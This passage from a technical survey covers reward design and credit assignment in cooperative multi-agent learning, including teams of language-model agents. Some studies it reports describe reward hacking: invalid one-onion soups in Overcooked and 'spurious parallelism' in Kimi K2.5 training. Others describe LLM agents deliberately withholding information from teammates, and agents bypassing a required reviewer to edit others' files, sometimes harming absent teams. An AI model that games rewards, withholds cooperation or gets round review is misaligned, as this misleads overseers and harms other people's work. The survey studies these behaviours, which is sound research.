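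A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, uses these measurements to revise the reward and can test drafts in short training runs. In a control condition, the model has the same tools and training budget but no module. In the "Eureka pattern", it sees the source code and training records but cannot investigate further. The procedure selects the final reward by task return. Urgun and Gungor then train new policies on it with five random seeds.

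| Average return | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Manual reward | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model without module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The module made little difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where the language model without it also added terms that distinguished valid from invalid cooking. In Forced Coordination, both versions with tools started from the built-in rewards, while the Eureka pattern started from the better manual reward, so the low score of 37.3 does not show that tools made the language model worse.

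Doubling the training in Forced Coordination cut the module's lead over the Eureka pattern from 22.1 to 4.9, with returns of 168.0 and 163.1. The version without the module rose to 101.9, or from 43% to 61% of the best return, but the gap in points grew because two of its five runs earned almost nothing. The 95% intervals for the module's lead over each of the other three rewards now included zero. The interval for the manual reward had already included zero with normal training (−8.8 to 50.3). Part of the module's advantage was therefore faster learning, and its effect on the final result is uncertain.

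### Who receives the intermediate reward

Under Overcooked's built-in rewards, a chef receives 3 for each onion it adds to a pot, 3 for taking a dish that the team needs and 5 for collecting cooked soup. Only the chef that acts receives the reward. In Forced Coordination, chefs trained on these rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

The simulator lets a chef start cooking before the recipe is complete, and it gives the reward of 5 regardless of what is in the soup. A one-onion soup therefore earns the cook 3 + 5 = 8. A valid three-onion soup earns it 9 + 5 + 10 = 24, where the 10 is its half of the delivery reward. This is also 8 per onion, but the cook has to wait for two more onions from a supplier that receives no intermediate reward for passing them.

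When a reward written by the language model penalised invalid soups, the chefs delivered nothing. The next version also shared the reward for useful onion placements between the chefs and added a small penalty for holding a dish too early. The return in a development run then rose from 0 to 110.7.

Urgun and Gungor tested the effect of sharing in two ways. The first used the manual reward, which has the same terms as the built-in rewards but splits every intermediate reward equally. The second used a control version of the reward selected by their method. In the selected reward, placing an onion earns 6 in total, with 4.5 going to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. The control version gives the cook all 6 and leaves the team total unchanged.

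| Average return in Forced Coordination | Shared between the chefs | Acting chef only |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reward | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Selected reward | about 68 | 0.4 |

The return fell with every seed. For the selected reward, useful onion placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier would still earn 10 from each valid delivery, but the chefs hardly ever make one by chance early in training. A share of the reward for each placement gives the supplier something to learn from before deliveries become more common. This explanation fits the return of 0 for chefs trained on the delivery reward alone.

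The evidence for sharing is much stronger than the evidence for the module. The selected reward averaged 87.2 with one set of five seeds and about 68 with the set used for the credit test. That difference is nearly as large as its lead over the manual reward. Urgun and Gungor also ran only one search per condition, so the module's result may be due to a lucky search. They tested only teams of two and a single language model.

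The study only partly supports Su and colleagues. Language models wrote much better rewards than the manual one in Asymmetric Advantages, but in Forced Coordination the Eureka pattern only matched the manual reward. People also designed the diagnostic module for each task, including its rules for which soups are valid and what counts as joint progress.

### Larger teams and changing rewards

In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) let the language model choose what to examine and write its own analysis programs. The model developed one reward on three battles in SMAX, a StarCraft-like simulator, and Urgun used that reward unchanged to train new teams of ten on two other battles. Their average win rate was 89.9%, compared with 51.0% for the simulator's own shaping. Rewards written by a language model that saw only standard training reports reached 84.2%, and a Eureka-style search reached 79.2%. The search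 that let the model choose what to examine made 155 calls to it instead of 18. Each figure again comes from a single search, and Urgun had examined one of the two test battles in pilot runs.

During development, agents trained with one draft reward won only 22 of 256 battles. The language model examined combat records, then removed penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and changed several other terms. Agents trained with the new draft won 238. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear which change helped.

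*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) revises the reward during training, as Su and colleagues propose. One language model diagnoses problems such as agents crowding around the same item, and another suggests new settings for the shaping reward. The system tries each suggestion briefly from the current point in training, alongside an unchanged copy. A fixed rule adopts a suggestion only if it improves the original task return. Wu and colleagues report better results than with fixed shaping in level-based foraging. The language models can only choose a mode, a strength and weights for components that people have already designed, which limits the damage from a bad suggestion.

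### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is used to find a reward that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour. Even with one agent, many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere always fits because it makes every policy equally good, and potential-based shaping can change a reward that fits without changing which policies are best.

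Rewards are even more ambiguous when there are several agents. *MA-UITD* (2026) notes that if the agents may have different interests, demonstrations can fit more than one set of rewards unless the designer adds assumptions. The paper assumes that each agent's reward depends only on the state the agents reach.

Suppose a robot always lets another robot through a door first. It may be rewarded for waiting, or it may receive nothing for waiting but value the other robot's gain. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. We could distinguish them by pairing the robot with a partner that gains nothing by going first, because only a robot rewarded for waiting would still have a reason to wait. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models each agent's reward as a weighted sum of its own interests and those of others. It proves that demonstrations from several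 groups of agents can resolve ambiguity that demonstrations from one group leave.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) learns a separate critic for each agent, and each critic averages over the other agents' actions. This extends a single-agent method to teams, but the designer still needs demonstrations of the coordination the agents are supposed to learn.

### Learning from preferences

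People can often say which of two attempts is better even if they cannot demonstrate the task. Preference-based methods usually assume that the probability of preferring attempt $\sigma_1$ to attempt $\sigma_0$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_0)} + e^{R(\sigma_1)}}$$

where R is the sum of the learned rewards over an attempt. If the sums are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will choose the first attempt 73% of the time. Training adjusts the learned rewards until such predictions fit the recorded choices. *O-MAPL* (2025) applies this idea to pairs of recorded team trajectories, and learns the reward and the policies together instead of in separate phases.

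Judgements of the whole team do not identify each agent's reward. Suppose R is the sum of the agents' rewards, $R_1 + R_2$. Adding any amount to $R_1$ and subtracting it from $R_2$ leaves R unchanged, so the model predicts the same preferences. In Forced Coordination, giving the chefs 4.5 and 1.5 for an onion fits any set of whole-team judgements as well as giving them 6 and 0, although one division led to a return of about 68 and the other to 0.4. A designer can avoid choosing a division by training on R as a team reward, but the learning algorithm then has to work out each agent's contribution.

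Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give each agent its own judge, which compares short segments of behaviour based on that agent's role and contribution to the team. Their method, MAGPIE, learns one reward per agent from these comparisons and trains the team on the sum of the rewards with QMIX.

They prove that, under strong assumptions, policies that maximise this sum form a Nash equilibrium. Each judge must prefer a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the true team return, much as a factored reward rises exactly when G does. The agent's gain in local reward must also outweigh any losses to the other agents. A judge who can meet the first condition already knows how each action affects the team, which is the hard part of credit assignment.

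MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward in three small navigation and communication tasks and on a simulated phone production line. But hand-written rules supplied all the preferences. On the production line, these rules scored completed work, overflowing buffers and energy use, which are also the three parts of the true reward. The experiments show that the method can learn from consistent comparisons, but they did not test whether people could provide them.

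Mu and colleagues also report that MAGPIE beat a method based on whole-team judgements. To imitate an overloaded human judge, they gave that method a random answer whenever the individual judges disagreed. This put that method at a disadvantage, so the comparison does not show how well people can judge a team.

A model that processes both images and text can also evaluate behaviour. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn each state of a simulated football match into an image. The model measures how well the image matches an instruction about cooperative attacking, and they use this similarity as a shaping potential. They report a higher win rate and play closer to human common sense. Like any shaping potential, the similarity score can help the agents find this style of play, but it cannot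 permanently increase the reward for it.

Even people are limited in what they can judge from images. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of single robots. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for robot arms handling objects, but at only 0.26 for humanoid robots. Success for humanoid robots can depend on quantities that are hard to judge by eye, such as forward speed in an awkward gait. Similarly, a video of two robots carrying a box would not show how hard each one was pushing.

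## Rewarding teams of language-model agents

In a typical team of language-model agents, one model plans, a second writes the solution and a third checks it. Each action is a whole message, which may be thousands of words long. COMA averages a critic's predictions over every action an agent could have taken, but there are too many possible messages to list, so a training algorithm can only sample a few alternatives. The agents often act in turn, so a poor plan affects everything that later agents write. Often the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the last agent's answer.

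The team may also change during the task, because a lead agent can create other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists five decisions that a lead agent could learn: when to create helpers, which agent should do each subtask, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among the 84 works Zhang collected by May 2026, none offered an explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when to stop, and only one estimated the contribution of a single message by comparing that message with alternatives.

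### How an idle agent shares the credit

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers. Under a team reward, both receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the Solver could have answered correctly alone, the Thinker receives 1 even if its message is useless, much like the lazy agents in earlier teams. Language models are already capable before this training starts, and in some pairs the Solver did better without the Thinker.

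Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the question alone. The Thinker's credit is a difference reward for the whole conversation:

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i}$$

Here $R_{\neg i}$ is the reward the team gets without agent i.

| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Team reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
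| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to check, so it needs a different signal. Li and colleagues give it a mixture of the team's result and its solo result.

Li and colleagues argue that CCPO discourages free-riding, but their theorem suggests a smaller effect. The Solver's solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its reward leaves the Thinker's average policy update unchanged, for the same reason that COMA's baseline does. Any benefit must come from less noise. If the team and the lone Solver each answer a question correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other, the average squared signal falls from 0.9 with the team reward to 0.18 with CCPO. If each succeeds only 10% of the time, it rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Subtracting the team's average reward on that question would give 0.09 in both cases, and GRPO, the optimiser in their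 main experiments, already makes a similar correction. They also reshape the credit before training on it, so neither the theorem nor this calculation describes their experiments exactly.

The results are mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems after training with GRPO.

| Model | MATH500, team reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, team reward | AMC23, CCPO |
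|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, so the gains are 5 to 11 more correct answers. AMC23 has only 40, so a change of 12.5 points is five problems. With a different optimiser, CCPO lowered the MATH500 score of another model, OLMo 3 7B, from 87.0 to 84.4. CCPO also made extra calls to the answer checker, and Li and colleagues did not match total computation across methods.

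In their second method, SEPO, the agents rate themselves and each other. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings shift each agent's reward by at most 0.2. A higher-rated agent gets a larger reward when the answer is correct and a larger penalty when it is wrong. If training also shaped the ratings, an agent on a team that is right more than half the time would gain by rating itself highly. SEPO did better than CCPO on some tests and worse on others.

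### Restoring the conversation and trying another message

If the agents read nothing but recorded text, a designer can return to any point in the conversation, replace one message and let the rest of the team continue. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this to calculate credit. Their method, C3, restores the moment at which an agent is about to write and samples n alternative messages from it. The later agents then finish the task c times for each alternative. Message j's estimated value and credit are

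$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_m, \qquad \hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k$$

The credit is the message's average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

In their training experiments, a Reasoner wrote two plans for each mathematics problem and an Actor wrote four solutions to each plan. Suppose three solutions to plan A are right and only one solution to plan B is. The same eight results give credit to both agents:

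| | Credit for the plan | Credit for a right solution | Credit for a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 3 of 4 right | 0.5 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Plan B, 1 of 4 right | −0.5 | 1 | −1/3 |

The Actor earns more for a correct solution to plan B because its other attempts at that plan failed. A team reward would treat all four correct solutions alike.

This arrangement also produces fewer messages: two plans and eight solutions make 10, while eight separate runs would produce 16. In a test that allowed messages of up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

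Chen and colleagues object to removing an agent, as CCPO does, because later agents then read something they would not normally receive. For example, an empty plan may confuse the Actor in a way that no real plan would. They prove that running more trials does not reduce the bias this causes. But the bias is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it does not change which message looks best. The bias matters more when a designer compares the contributions of different agents.

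To check how well C3 assigns credit, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages by the average result of 16 fresh continuations each. C3's rankings from 4 continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the data C3 had collected reached only 0.29, and it still fell short of C3 with four times as much data. FLARE's replays had also shown that a learned critic can assign credit poorly.

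They then trained the pair from the same starting model, Qwen3 4B, with three kinds of credit. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, with messages limited to 512 tokens.

| Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO's critic | 69.3% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| One score for the whole run (MAGRPO) | 74.5% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 93.4% |

The 8.3-point lead on MATH500 is much larger than the variation between runs. With the 2,048-token limit and a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the starting model by only 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO. Some of the large gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to finish within a tight limit, though each of the 2,048-token averages comes from a single trained model.

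Credit is harder to estimate in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the first of ten agents hardly affected the result, which left little to rank. By their formula, matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take roughly a hundred continuations per message in each half instead of two. Chen and colleagues call C3's credit "exact", but this only means that it is right on average, and with few continuations it can still be mostly noise.

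The method also requires a complete record, including the results of any database search an agent runs. Restoring the text of a conversation does not undo a payment or return a website to its earlier state. If something outside the record affects what happens next, the credit may be biased.

### Estimating credit without more checks

Replaying is expensive when each final check is expensive, for example because it runs a long set of software tests. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, use only the rewards already collected. Their method is for agents that act in a fixed order, and it assumes that the expected team reward is a sum with one term per agent, as VDN assumes for the team's value:

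$$f(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(a_k)$$

A single regression on a batch of past runs estimates all the terms. Two long messages are hardly ever identical, so the designer has to choose features that describe them. Agent k's credit then has two parts:

$$\hat A_k = \underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_k]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_k] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j]\Big)}_{\text{through later agents}}$$

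All the averages take the earlier agents' messages as given.

Suppose a planner writes short and long plans equally often, and the regression assigns a value of 0.2 to short plans and 0.3 to long ones. A programmer then either tests the code, which is worth 0.5, or doesn't, which is worth 0.1. The programmer tests 80% of the time after a short plan and 30% of the time after a long one. The direct credit for a short plan is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The programmer's expected contribution is 0.42 after a short plan and 0.32 on average, so the credit for the short plan's effect on the programmer is 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10. The short plan's total credit is −0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05, which is positive even though its direct credit is negative.

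COSAC estimates the second part by sampling replies from the later agents, without checking the results. It updates the agents in the order they act, so when it reaches agent k, the later agents still have the policies that produced the data. Their sampled replies therefore need no correction for recent learning.

Deshmukh and colleagues measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a team earns during training than the best it could have earned. On Python programming tasks, regret was 61% lower with COSAC than with a shared credit signal. On science questions that the agents answered by consensus, it was 17% lower with COSAC than with the best other method that used no critic.

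The sum can hide contributions that depend on each other. If two agents earn a reward of 1 only when they choose different options, and each picks either option half the time, both options have the same average value, so neither agent gets any credit for its choice. Deshmukh and colleagues handled such a game by adding terms for pairs of agents, but the designer has to know that these terms are needed.

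| Method | What it compares | Extra work | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | The result with and without one agent | Runs without that agent, and checks of their results | Later agents react to the missing message |
| C3 | Several messages from one agent at the same point | Later agents finish every alternative, and each result needs a check | The record is incomplete, or there are too few continuations |
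| COSAC | A message's estimated effect with the agent's average | Sampled replies, with no further checks | Contributions do not add up |

### Rewarding a lead agent for using helpers

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can split a task among helpers working in parallel. During training, only the lead agent learns. The helpers are copies of earlier versions of the model with fixed policies, and the algorithm treats their answers as part of the environment. This avoids the non-stationarity that learning helpers would cause and the need to divide credit among them. However, the helpers do not learn to work better with the lead agent.

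The lead agent's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the agent for creating helpers, the second depends on the share of subtasks that the helpers finish, and the last scores the result of the task. Training gradually reduces the weights on the first two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero.

A made-up example shows why the Kimi Team added these terms. Suppose the lead agent solves 60% of tasks alone but at first only 50% when it divides the work, because it does so badly. It gets a reward of 0.2 for creating helpers and up to 0.2 more for finished subtasks.

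| Behaviour of the lead agent | Task result only | With the parallel term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates helpers that finish nothing, and works alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Divides the work, and helpers finish 90% of it | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Gives helpers trivial subtasks, and works alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the task result were the only reward, the agent would learn to work by itself and never practise dividing tasks, which the Kimi Team calls *serial collapse*. The parallel term makes dividing the work earn more reward than working alone, but it also rewards creating useless helpers, a form of reward hacking that the team calls *spurious parallelism*. The finish term makes real division earn more than creating helpers that finish nothing.

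The last row shows a remaining loophole, since helpers can easily finish trivial subtasks. Reducing the bonus weights to zero closes it, because only the task result then counts. If practice has raised the success rate from dividing the work above 60%, the agent has a reason to keep dividing it. If not, it should go back to working alone. The bonuses work like the temporary bonus for lifting the box. They are not potential-based, so keeping them could permanently favour the wrong behaviour.

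A limit on time also gives the agent a reason to use helpers. The Kimi Team counts *critical steps*, which include only the slowest helper at each stage t:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

If the lead agent takes one step to divide 30 steps of work equally among three helpers, the total is 1 + 10 = 11. If one helper gets 28 steps and the others get one each, the total is 29. Creating more helpers therefore saves time only if it shortens the longest subtask. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this measure is meant to make working through everything in sequence impractical.

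On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts from the web, the score rose from 72.7 with one agent to 79.0 with helpers, and the team was up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information, the score rose from 60.6 to 78.4. However, a single agent that cleared its working memory when it filled up scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the team. These comparisons do not show how much each reward term contributed.

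Later Kimi systems are larger. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the service now runs on Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, and can use up to 300 helpers at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls per task. Kimi's announcement of K3 mentions an analysis of gravitational waves that used more than 20 helpers at once, but does not describe how the lead agent was rewarded.

More helpers do not necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 problems. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. GPT-5.4 had the highest average accuracy, 50.5 compared with 32.8 for Kimi K2.5. The lead agents could not use tools or answer by themselves, so this setting differs from the one Kimi K2.5 was trained in. Most models were weakest at combining the helpers'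 results, a skill that neither of Kimi's two extra terms rewards directly.

### Cooperation without team training

Other experiments put existing models into teams without training them on the team's results. The models read about an incentive in their instructions instead of learning from it over many attempts.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task needed four pieces of information, which other agents often held. Agents could request and send information for free, and a public list showed who had what. The researchers told the agents to maximise the group's total revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed and answering every request.

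The table gives each model's total as a percentage of 204. In the last two columns, the experimenters automated either the requests or the replies.

| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when the system answered its requests, so it could do the tasks. Automating the requests did not help, which suggests that the problem was a failure to send information. Yadav and colleagues also found written reasoning in which agents explicitly decided to withhold information, though such reasoning may not reveal the real cause of their behaviour.

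Unwillingness to share explains o3-mini's results less well, because it does not account for the drop when requests became automatic. When o3-mini's agents made their own requests, they answered 95% of those they received, yet the total fell from 50% to 17% with automatic requests. The agents may have handled so many automatic requests badly.

The finding that more capable models did not cooperate better is also uncertain. The correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, but with only eight models the true relationship could be strongly positive or strongly negative. All eight models date from 2025. SwarmBench does not show whether the finding holds for newer models, because it tests how a lead agent organises helpers rather than whether equals choose to help each other.

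Yadav and colleagues found that spelling out what to request, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble with the task itself. They also tried a bonus of about 10% for each truthful reply, which gave agents an individual reason to do what their instructions already asked. This helped the models that withheld information.

Agents can also help each other too readily. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in shared software, with no common reward. Each agent could change its own files but had to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often asked the file's owner directly, or the owner made the change without being asked. The owner had permission to edit the file, but doing so for another agent bypassed the review.

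Across four models, such favours occurred in 58.8% of runs in an artificial test environment and 95% of runs with realistic software. In some tasks in the artificial environment, one way of helping would break something that an absent team relied on. On these tasks, 43.7% of completed favours harmed the absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. A bonus for helping, like the one that worked for Yadav and colleagues, could make this worse unless the agents also lost reward for the harm.

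Choudhury and colleagues propose limiting each agent to the files that its own task requires. This rules out favours by definition, but it also prevents harmless help. A less strict rule would allow a favour if a reliable test showed that it harmed nobody else. They did not try that rule, and the test may be hard to build when nobody knows who depends on a file.

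## Testing whether the agents have learned to coordinate

Whether an engineer or a language model wrote the reward, the designer still has to find out what the agents learned from it. A high training return is not enough, because agents can collect intermediate rewards without doing the job, and can do the job without coordinating. We suggest testing in this order:

1. Choose the team score G before training, and score every team on G alone, without shaping terms.
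2. Train the same learner, with the same budget, on the candidate reward, a team reward and a simple local reward.
3. Keep the total reward at each step the same and change only which agents receive it.
4. Check who does the work and whether the agents respond to one another.
5. Pair the agents with unfamiliar partners, then change the team and the layout.

### Comparing rewards on the same score

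*Coordination Matters* shows why shaping terms should stay out of the score. In its task-allocation simulator, when several agents pick the same task, the closest keeps it and the others lose a turn. The paper compares three learners trained with and without a penalty of 1 for each lost turn. The penalty changed the task return by less than 0.4%, but it reduced conflicts by 22%, 12% and 4%. If the score had included the penalty, only the agents trained with it would have lost points for conflicts, even though the others had more of them.

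The next two steps can have several outcomes:

| Result on G | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The candidate beats both simple rewards | It gives the agents useful information that the others lack |
| The candidate only matches the team reward | Its extra terms are unnecessary |
| The candidate only matches the local reward | The agents hardly affect each other, or the local reward already captures how they do |
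| The team reward does worst | Agents cannot detect their own effect on the shared result |
| The local reward does worst | Agents get in each other's way or neglect joint work |
| G falls when only the recipients change | It matters who gets the credit |
| G stays the same when only the recipients change | Any advantage comes from what the terms reward, or when |

Changing which agents receive the reward can have a large effect, as in the Overcooked runs that rewarded only the acting chef. The test needs a learning algorithm that trains each agent on its own reward.

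### High scores without coordination

In Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, either chef can make soup alone, or one can pass onions to the other over a counter. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), Biswas, Palod and colleagues counted useful handovers, in which one chef puts an object down, the other picks it up and it ends up in a delivered soup. Agents from two training methods, COLE and HSP, both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 useful handovers and HSP's averaged 1.8.

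Thirty-one people then played with agents from four methods. In Forced Coordination, where neither chef can make soup alone, the score correlated strongly with useful handovers (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, and the agents ignored 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started. These percentages may be too high, because a person can put an onion down without meaning to offer it. Counting handovers also leaves out coordination that consists of chefs keeping out of each other's way.

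*Coordination Matters* found that learning methods with nearly equal returns can differ widely in how often their agents conflict. It compared pairs of methods 276 times, and in 121 of these comparisons the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns to conflicts as the other's. But agents can also have few conflicts because they are doing little. In a simulated warehouse, four robots trained with MAPPO blocked each other much less often than four trained with IPPO, but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for the IPPO robots.

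To measure an agent's contribution, a designer can calculate its difference reward in the trained team. A value near zero means either that the agent did little or that a teammate was doing the same work. Removing both agents together can distinguish these cases. In the three-site example, removing both agents from site A lowers the score by 1.

### Tasks that need no reaction to partners

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), long the most popular benchmark for cooperative teams, starts every battle on a given map with the same units in the same positions. In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested whether agents need to observe these battles at all. They trained "open-loop" policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number, so each agent could learn little more than a fixed sequence of actions.

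The open-loop policies did worse overall than ordinary ones, but with MAPPO they did equally well on several maps, and the open-loop approach failed to produce a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's team values with every feature of the battle hidden. For most of an episode, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average value.

On some StarCraft maps, the agents' actions fit together because they trained together, but no agent reacts to another. High win rates on these maps are evidence that a method can find a good joint sequence of actions, but only weak evidence that its agents respond to teammates. This applies to some of the results for QMIX, QPLEX and COMA.

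SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions, and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. Open-loop policies failed on all its maps, although Ellis and colleagues used only three random seeds per method. In a harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, so teammates have to infer its position from that agent's behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO did much worse in this version than when every agent could see the enemies within its range.

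Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, using ten seeds. Memory reliably improved returns in only 16 scenarios. They also question whether the redesign of SMAC worked as intended. In a simulator modelled on StarCraft, a teammate's private information helped predict an agent's actions in six of nine scenarios based on the old maps and two of three based on the new ones, though three new-map scenarios are too few to settle the question. The results also depend on the learner, since memory brought no reliable benefit even in Hanabi, a game built on hidden information.

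Tessera and colleagues also measured how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action, beyond what j's own past reveals:

$$\mathrm{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I\big(\tau^i_{t-1};\, A^j_t \,\big|\, \tau^j_{t-1}\big)$$

Here τ is an agent's history of observations and actions, and I is the information gained. Suppose j seems equally likely to go left or right. The gain is one bit if we can then determine j's direction from i's history, and zero if i's history doesn't change the odds.

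By this measure, 30 of the 37 scenarios showed influence over time, but the threshold was lenient. A scenario counted if the value for just one agent, under one training setup, exceeded the average obtained after shuffling the agents' actions. One agent's actions may also predict another's because both react to the same event. To test for influence directly, a designer can restore a saved state, change one agent's action and see whether its partner then behaves differently.

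### Unfamiliar partners

In *cross-play*, the experimenter pairs agents that trained separately. For two teams of two, with joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the cross-play score is

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\big]$$

where J is the expected return and the superscript gives the agent's position in the team. Suppose one pair of robots has learned to pass the obstacle on the left and another pair on the right. Each pair earns 10. After a swap, one mixed pair breaks formation for 0 and the other collides for −10, so the cross-play score is −5. The original scores give no warning of this.

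In Hanabi, players give each other limited hints about the colour and rank of their hidden cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a private convention in which the hint "blue" means "play your first card". A partner from another training run has no way to know this. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) treats such conventions as a sign that the benchmark may be badly designed.

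*Other-play* uses a game's symmetries to discourage arbitrary conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains that one player sees the colours in a random order that changes every game. This stops the agents from using "blue" to mean the first card. They tend instead to hint at the rank of a playable card, which is easier for a stranger to interpret.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) also tested agents with people who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and reports that the other-play agent could play with them. A comparison agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents from other seeds. The experimenters chose it for its good cross-play, so a typical self-play agent would probably do worse.

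Other-play was less successful with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves (self-play), 17.36 with agents from other training runs (cross-play) and 12.18 in teams with bots that imitate people. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, had a much smaller gap between their self-play and cross-play scores.

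Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked in 2019 to study cooperation between people and AI. Fictitious co-play, a later method, trains an agent with a varied population of partners, but those partners may not include one that plays the way a particular person wants to. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person tried to make tomato soup. The agent ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

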